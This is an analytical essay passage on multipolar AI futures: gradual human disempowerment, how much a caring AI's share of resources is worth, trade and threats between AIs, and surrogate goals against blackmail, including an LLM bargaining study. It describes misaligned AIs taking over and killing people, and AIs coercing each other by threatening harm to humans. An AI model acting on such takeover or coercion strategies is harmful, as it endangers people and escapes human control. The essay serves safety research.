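People could also lose control even if every AI did roughly what its owner wanted. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) tells a story about software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that companies which don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs no human workers. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so courts and regulators can't identify any harm. By the time people realise the companies are not serving their long-term interests, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The machines then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

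Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate to keep up. Critch compares this kind of process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Distracting one friend achieves little, because the others keep going and that friend soon catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one AI company would leave the pressure to automate in place, and another company would take over its part. Critch therefore wants people to reduce this pressure as well as align individual systems.

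One objection is that an aligned company could join the production web, automate everything and still pay its profits to its shareholders, who would use them to keep people alive. This applies the strategy-stealing assumption to firms. But the companies in Critch's story are not fully aligned, because their real objectives are networks of numbers that nobody understands. If they were fully aligned, their owners should do well. People who own no shares would have less to rely on, and even owners might collectively lose control, although each of them profits from automating.

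Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of output. If AI did the work, much of that income would stop reaching people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

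These losses could reinforce each other. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more. People who expected AI to take over a profession would stop training for it, which would speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. They conclude that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

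Oil states are a partial test of the claim about governments. Several of them, such as Saudi Arabia, give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived. This suggests people could keep their influence if they secured it early. But Norway's government still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and a fully automated state would not.

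Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise. People's beliefs also change the outcome, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it. Jedlička therefore argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself. Those reactions could cause reversals and sudden changes that nobody would predict by extending a smooth trend.

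This is a fair criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in each part of society would weaken resistance in the others, but this only partly answers it. Still, Jedlička shows only that people would probably resist, not that they would win. Strikes and mutinies work only while employers and armies still need people. Resistance would be most effective early, when the harm is hardest to see. A country that slowed down alone would also have the same problem as Bostrom's taxing states, because its rivals could carry on without it.

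Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems with different final goals. A thousand copies of one obedient model, working for a thousand competing companies, could cause it just as well. More varied systems would therefore do little to prevent it, and having fewer developers would not help much if their customers kept competing. A single authority over the whole economy could end that competition, but people would then depend entirely on whoever controlled it.

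## What people would get if only some systems cared about them

Competition might eliminate concern for people in some systems but not in others. Suppose the systems that still care about people hold a tenth of all resources, and no rival can take that share. This could be almost as good for people as if those systems held everything, or it could mean losing nine-tenths of the future's potential value. The outcome depends mostly on how value grows with resources, and partly on what the owners of the rest want.

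### How much a tenth is worth

If value grows in proportion to resources, so that two flourishing galaxies are exactly twice as good as one, then a tenth of the resources gives a tenth of the value. But value might instead grow with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If there are 10^20 units in total, having them all is then worth 20 and having a tenth of them, 10^19, is worth 19, which is 95 per cent of the value.

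This affects the choice between one system and many. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, people would have a 10 per cent chance of getting everything with one system, and would be nearly certain to get a tenth with many.

| How value grows with resources | A certain tenth | A 10 per cent chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10% | 10% |
| With the square root | 32% | 10% |
| With the logarithm, from 1 unit to 10^20 | 95% | 10% |
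| Not at all, once people are safe and comfortable | 100% | 10% |

The 95 per cent figure depends on where the scale starts. If people needed 10^18 units before the future was worth anything, a tenth of the total would be worth only half as much as the whole.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a great future is hard to reach on most plausible moral views. They estimate that civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

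Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if value levels off somewhere, as many people feel it must, this helps less than it seems to. If the value of the whole universe levels off, humanity can move only a tiny distance along the curve, because the universe probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations, and a tiny piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. If instead only the value of humanity's own contribution levels off, and good and bad things do so separately, a little misery could matter a great deal. If one happy star system gets more than halfway to the most good possible, one miserable star system gets more than halfway to the most bad possible, and could spoil a future in which the other 10^22 stars were wonderful. On that view, the size of the caring systems' share matters less than whether anyone else creates misery.

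Some readers will think a theory with that result must be mistaken. Still, the argument shows that "a tenth is plenty" is a substantial moral claim when it is about the whole long-run future, though it is much easier to defend for people now living.

### Survival is cheap

Forethought's *Better Futures* distinguishes *Surviving*, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *Flourishing*, the expected value of the future if humanity survives. If systems that cared about people held a tenth of everything, the world might do very well on Surviving but badly on Flourishing.

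According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, keeping everyone alive would probably slow an AI industrial expansion by less than a month. That delay would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. If systems that cared about people held a tenth of all resources, their share would be at least 100 million times larger than that loss.

Even a system that cared very slightly about people might keep them alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might give AIs this much concern, much as people would probably be reluctant to let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out. People would then survive, but they would get only a very small share of the future.

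However, a system that cares slightly about people may not be willing to give up even a small fraction of its resources for them. A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies, and a system that would rather have one more galaxy than keep humanity alive won't give up even one, however many it already has. Redwood Research put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at perhaps 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough at around 20 per cent. Its overall guess was that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people and carry a 25 per cent risk of extinction. These numbers come from self-described low-effort notes, so they are useful mainly as a sign that slight concern might matter a lot.

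An AI's slight concern for people is less likely to protect them when there are several AIs. If the AIs are racing to expand and can't coordinate, one that pauses to protect people may lose a substantial share of its resources rather than a billionth. With more rogue AIs, it is also more likely that one of them would gain from killing a great many people, for instance with a pandemic.

The location of the caring systems' resources also matters. These systems could hold a tenth of all resources and still do little for living people if their share consisted of distant factories while another system controlled the Earth and boiled its oceans to cool its computers. They would need to control the Earth or trade for its protection, and have enough resources to defend it.

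### When trade makes a small share go further

Caring systems might end up with far more than a tenth of the value, because the resources they want most may not interest anyone else. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) illustrates this with a simple model of three types of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas*, named after Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. *Rivals* want just as much of it for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space. *Easygoers* want things they can get enough of, such as a pleasant Milky Way, and care little about what happens further away.

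All three groups then bid for space. The easygoers push up the price of nearby galaxies but leave distant ones cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones between them. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals of equal average wealth, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value, regardless of the number of easygoers.

Suppose ten out of 100 equally powerful AI systems are bodhisattvas. If the other 90 are all easygoers, the bodhisattvas get almost the whole future. If ten of the 90 are rivals, the bodhisattvas get half, and if 30 are rivals, they get a quarter. If all 90 are rivals, the bodhisattvas gain nothing from trade and get a tenth.

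So a lot depends on how greedy the misaligned systems are. A system that mainly wanted to finish its tasks might be an easygoer, but selection pressure would favour systems that always wanted more. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect very wealthy agents to focus on whichever of their wants are hardest to satisfy, so an easygoer that had filled the Milky Way might still come to want other galaxies.

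Forethought's model is about people, and its author estimates very roughly that between one person in four and one in a million could be a bodhisattva. The table assumes that one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column also assumes that one in 100,000 is a *destroyer*, any one of whom would ruin everything.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
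|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | near 0 |

Adding powerholders helps a lot until at least one of them is probably a bodhisattva. After that, adding more mainly increases the chance of a destroyer. Based on these considerations alone, Forethought estimates that the best number is between 10,000 and a million. The author thinks the true figure is probably higher, partly because the model leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness and the illegitimate ways people often gain it. The author also gives the risk from destroyers less weight than the benefits of diversity, because a lone destroyer probably couldn't ruin everything.

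A dozen AI systems would be far too few at these rates, but the rates for AIs could be very different. Developers are trying to build systems that care about people, so bodhisattvas might be much more common among AIs than among humans. But the model assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people do, and if systems with similar training differ less than that, a thousand of them might add little more than one would.

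### Deals between systems that all want everything

Rivals can still trade if the same resources can serve both sides. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a group that values only bliss and another that mainly values wisdom, which could together build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But two groups that want to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Similarly, a system with a slightly distorted idea of human welfare might be a worse trading partner for people than one that wanted something unrelated and limited.

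Rivals who all care a little about the same thing can also gain by agreeing to spend their resources on it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a flourishing civilisation, and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations. If they all agree to spend their galaxies on flourishing civilisations, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much as their own simulations, which makes each of them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

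Twelve AI systems could make the same kind of deal about people. Suppose each has one unit of resources and values resources spent on people a tenth as much as resources spent on its own project. If each spends its unit on its own project, it gets 1. If all twelve spend their units on people, each gets 12 × 0.1, or 1.2. People would then receive everything, although no system cared about them very much. If each system valued spending on people only a twentieth as much, the deal would be worth 0.6 to each and people would get nothing. The deal is better for the systems only if that fraction is above one in twelve, and this threshold falls as the number of systems rises.

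Each system would do better still by keeping its own unit while the other eleven contributed, which would get it 1 + 1.1, or 2.1. Forethought thinks this free-rider problem is surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even for superintelligences, and prefers widely shared power under a government that can tax. Here too, having many systems helps people much more if there is an authority above the systems.

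### Having no share at all

The cases so far assume that somebody with power cares about people at least a little. In 2024, Joe Carlsmith asked whether a world of many powerful systems would be any better than a world with one for someone whose exact values none of them shared. The worry comes from "value fragility", the idea that even slightly different values lead to very different worlds when a powerful agent pursues them to the limit. If one misaligned superintelligence would leave a universe that people found worthless, twenty might do the same.

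Carlsmith noticed that people often feel safer with many systems even when none of the systems shares their values, but couldn't find a very strong reason for the feeling. If the systems divided the universe, one might fill its part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumb-tacks, which is no better for people than paperclips everywhere. If they merged their goals instead, the result would again be one agent with the wrong values. One of the many might happen to share people's values, but people would then have a share of the power, which is a different case.

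Another possible answer is that rivals would stop each other from pursuing any goal to the extreme. Carlsmith couldn't think of a convincing example, since a system that can reach only a few galaxies can still turn every atom in them into staples. Others hope that agents with different values would improve each other by living together, as people in a society do. Carlsmith wanted an explanation of how this would make the result better for a person with no power.

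Two answers are more promising. One is what Carlsmith calls niceness, meaning that a system might place some value on things going well by other agents' standards, whatever those are. The other is the pooling of weakly shared values. None of the twelve systems in the example had human values, yet together they would have spent everything on people. Both answers require the systems to care about people, at least weakly or indirectly. If they don't, Carlsmith's doubt seems right, and diversity does nothing for people directly.

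The doubt is also weaker if AI values are nearly right. Systems that try to be helpful and honest, but have slightly odd ideas of what those words mean, have values much closer to people's than a system that only tries to make staples. It is unclear whether their values would stay close if they had far more power.

### Caring makes people hostages

Trade lets a caring system get more of what it wants by offering others what they want, but other systems can also take resources from it by threatening what it cares about. Suppose a rival that is indifferent to people demands 4 units of resources from a caring system and threatens to harm people if it refuses. The rival would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat, and the caring system would count the harm as a loss of 50.

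| | Caring system | Rival | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | Unharmed |
| The caring system pays | −4 | +4 | Unharmed |
| It refuses, and the rival carries out the threat | −50 | −1 | Harmed |

The caring system does better to give in if it thinks there is more than an 8 per cent chance that the rival would carry out its threat. A system that didn't care about people would lose nothing by refusing, so nobody would threaten it this way.

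The rival may want to commit in advance to carrying out its threat, since it would otherwise have no reason to spend the extra unit. With that commitment, it gains on average from making threats if the caring system gives in more than 20 per cent of the time. If the caring system gives in a quarter of the time, the rival gains an average of a quarter of a unit per threat, but people are harmed in three cases out of four.

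A firm policy of never giving in to threats would remove the rival's reason to make them, if the rival learned of the policy in time. But each side might commit before learning of the other's commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflicts between powerful AIs, warns that credible commitments could allow AIs to lock in incompatible demands. The ability to make binding promises therefore makes threats more dangerous, even though it also makes peaceful deals possible.

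Even rare threats could ruin a good future. If 1 per cent of all resources went to carrying out threats, and bad things mattered as much as good ones, the future would lose about 2 per cent of its value. If bad things mattered 100 times as much, that 1 per cent would outweigh everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude in *Convergence and Compromise* that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, even considerable sacrifice. Laws against blackmail could help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that no existing legal system excludes every threat of this kind, and they doubt that all sides would agree to one that did.

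### Giving threats a harmless target

Another remedy is a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim that draws threats away from what matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined an agent that comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill someone, and if the agent refuses to pay, the result is only a useless ball of platinum.

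In the earlier example, the caring system could count it as a loss of 50 if the rival destroyed one unit of the rival's own resources. The rival could then threaten to do that instead of harming people. It would risk the same unit and could expect the same payment, so it would have no reason to object. If it carried out the threat, people would be unharmed. The caring system could still lose resources to blackmail, because a surrogate goal only reduces the harm from threats that fail and are carried out.

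The rival must believe the surrogate goal is real. The rival might also threaten both people and the surrogate goal to make its threat bigger. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing larger and larger spheres, so that a blackmailer can raise the stakes without involving people. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a major obstacle, since the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other.

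Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several systems care about people. If three systems value people but each has a different surrogate goal, one threat against people still puts pressure on all three. It might extract 12 units, while a threat against one surrogate goal would extract 4. The systems would need to choose the same surrogate goal or find another way to make threats against the surrogates as rewarding as threats against people, which Baumann considers a difficult coordination problem.

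In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an agent's owner, for example with $100 of hostile advertising unless the owner leaves a market. In the surrogate version, the blackmailer threatens to burn $100 instead. The agent should give in equally often in both versions.

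Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which a model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then answered the translation without seeing the original. These two methods performed about equally well, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

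The tests are encouraging but limited. The agent could only give in or refuse, and the training experiments used GPT-3.5, a very old model. Oesterheld and colleagues also measured only how the threatened agent responded. People's safety would depend on whether an intelligent blackmailer would switch to the harmless target, which they did not test.

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, however the bargaining goes. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), studied such changes for AIs that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. That ability could limit the damage when negotiations fail, but only if the systems can understand each other well enough.

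### When only one system is left

A singleton would have no rivals, so nobody could use people as hostages against it. If it cared about people only slightly, it could use the billionth of its resources needed to keep them alive without falling behind a competitor. A dozen competing systems with the same slight concern might fail to keep people alive.

For someone who thinks value is proportional to resources, a guaranteed tenth of all resources is worth as much as a 10 per cent chance of getting everything, before considering threats and trade. The risk of threats is a reason to prefer a single system, while the chance to trade with easygoers is a reason to prefer many. If threats used 1 per cent of resources and suffering mattered 100 times as much as happiness, the single system would be far better, unless it caused suffering for its own reasons. If a tenth of the systems cared about people,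 a tenth were rivals and the rest were easygoers, a world with many systems could achieve half of the possible value, even if value is proportional to resources.

Someone who mainly wants living people to be safe and comfortable will at first strongly prefer many systems, since a secure tenth is far more than enough. With a single system, everything depends on one set of goals, and if those goals leave people out, no other system can offer it anything in exchange for sparing them. Only a high risk of war, racing or carried-out threats would reverse that preference.
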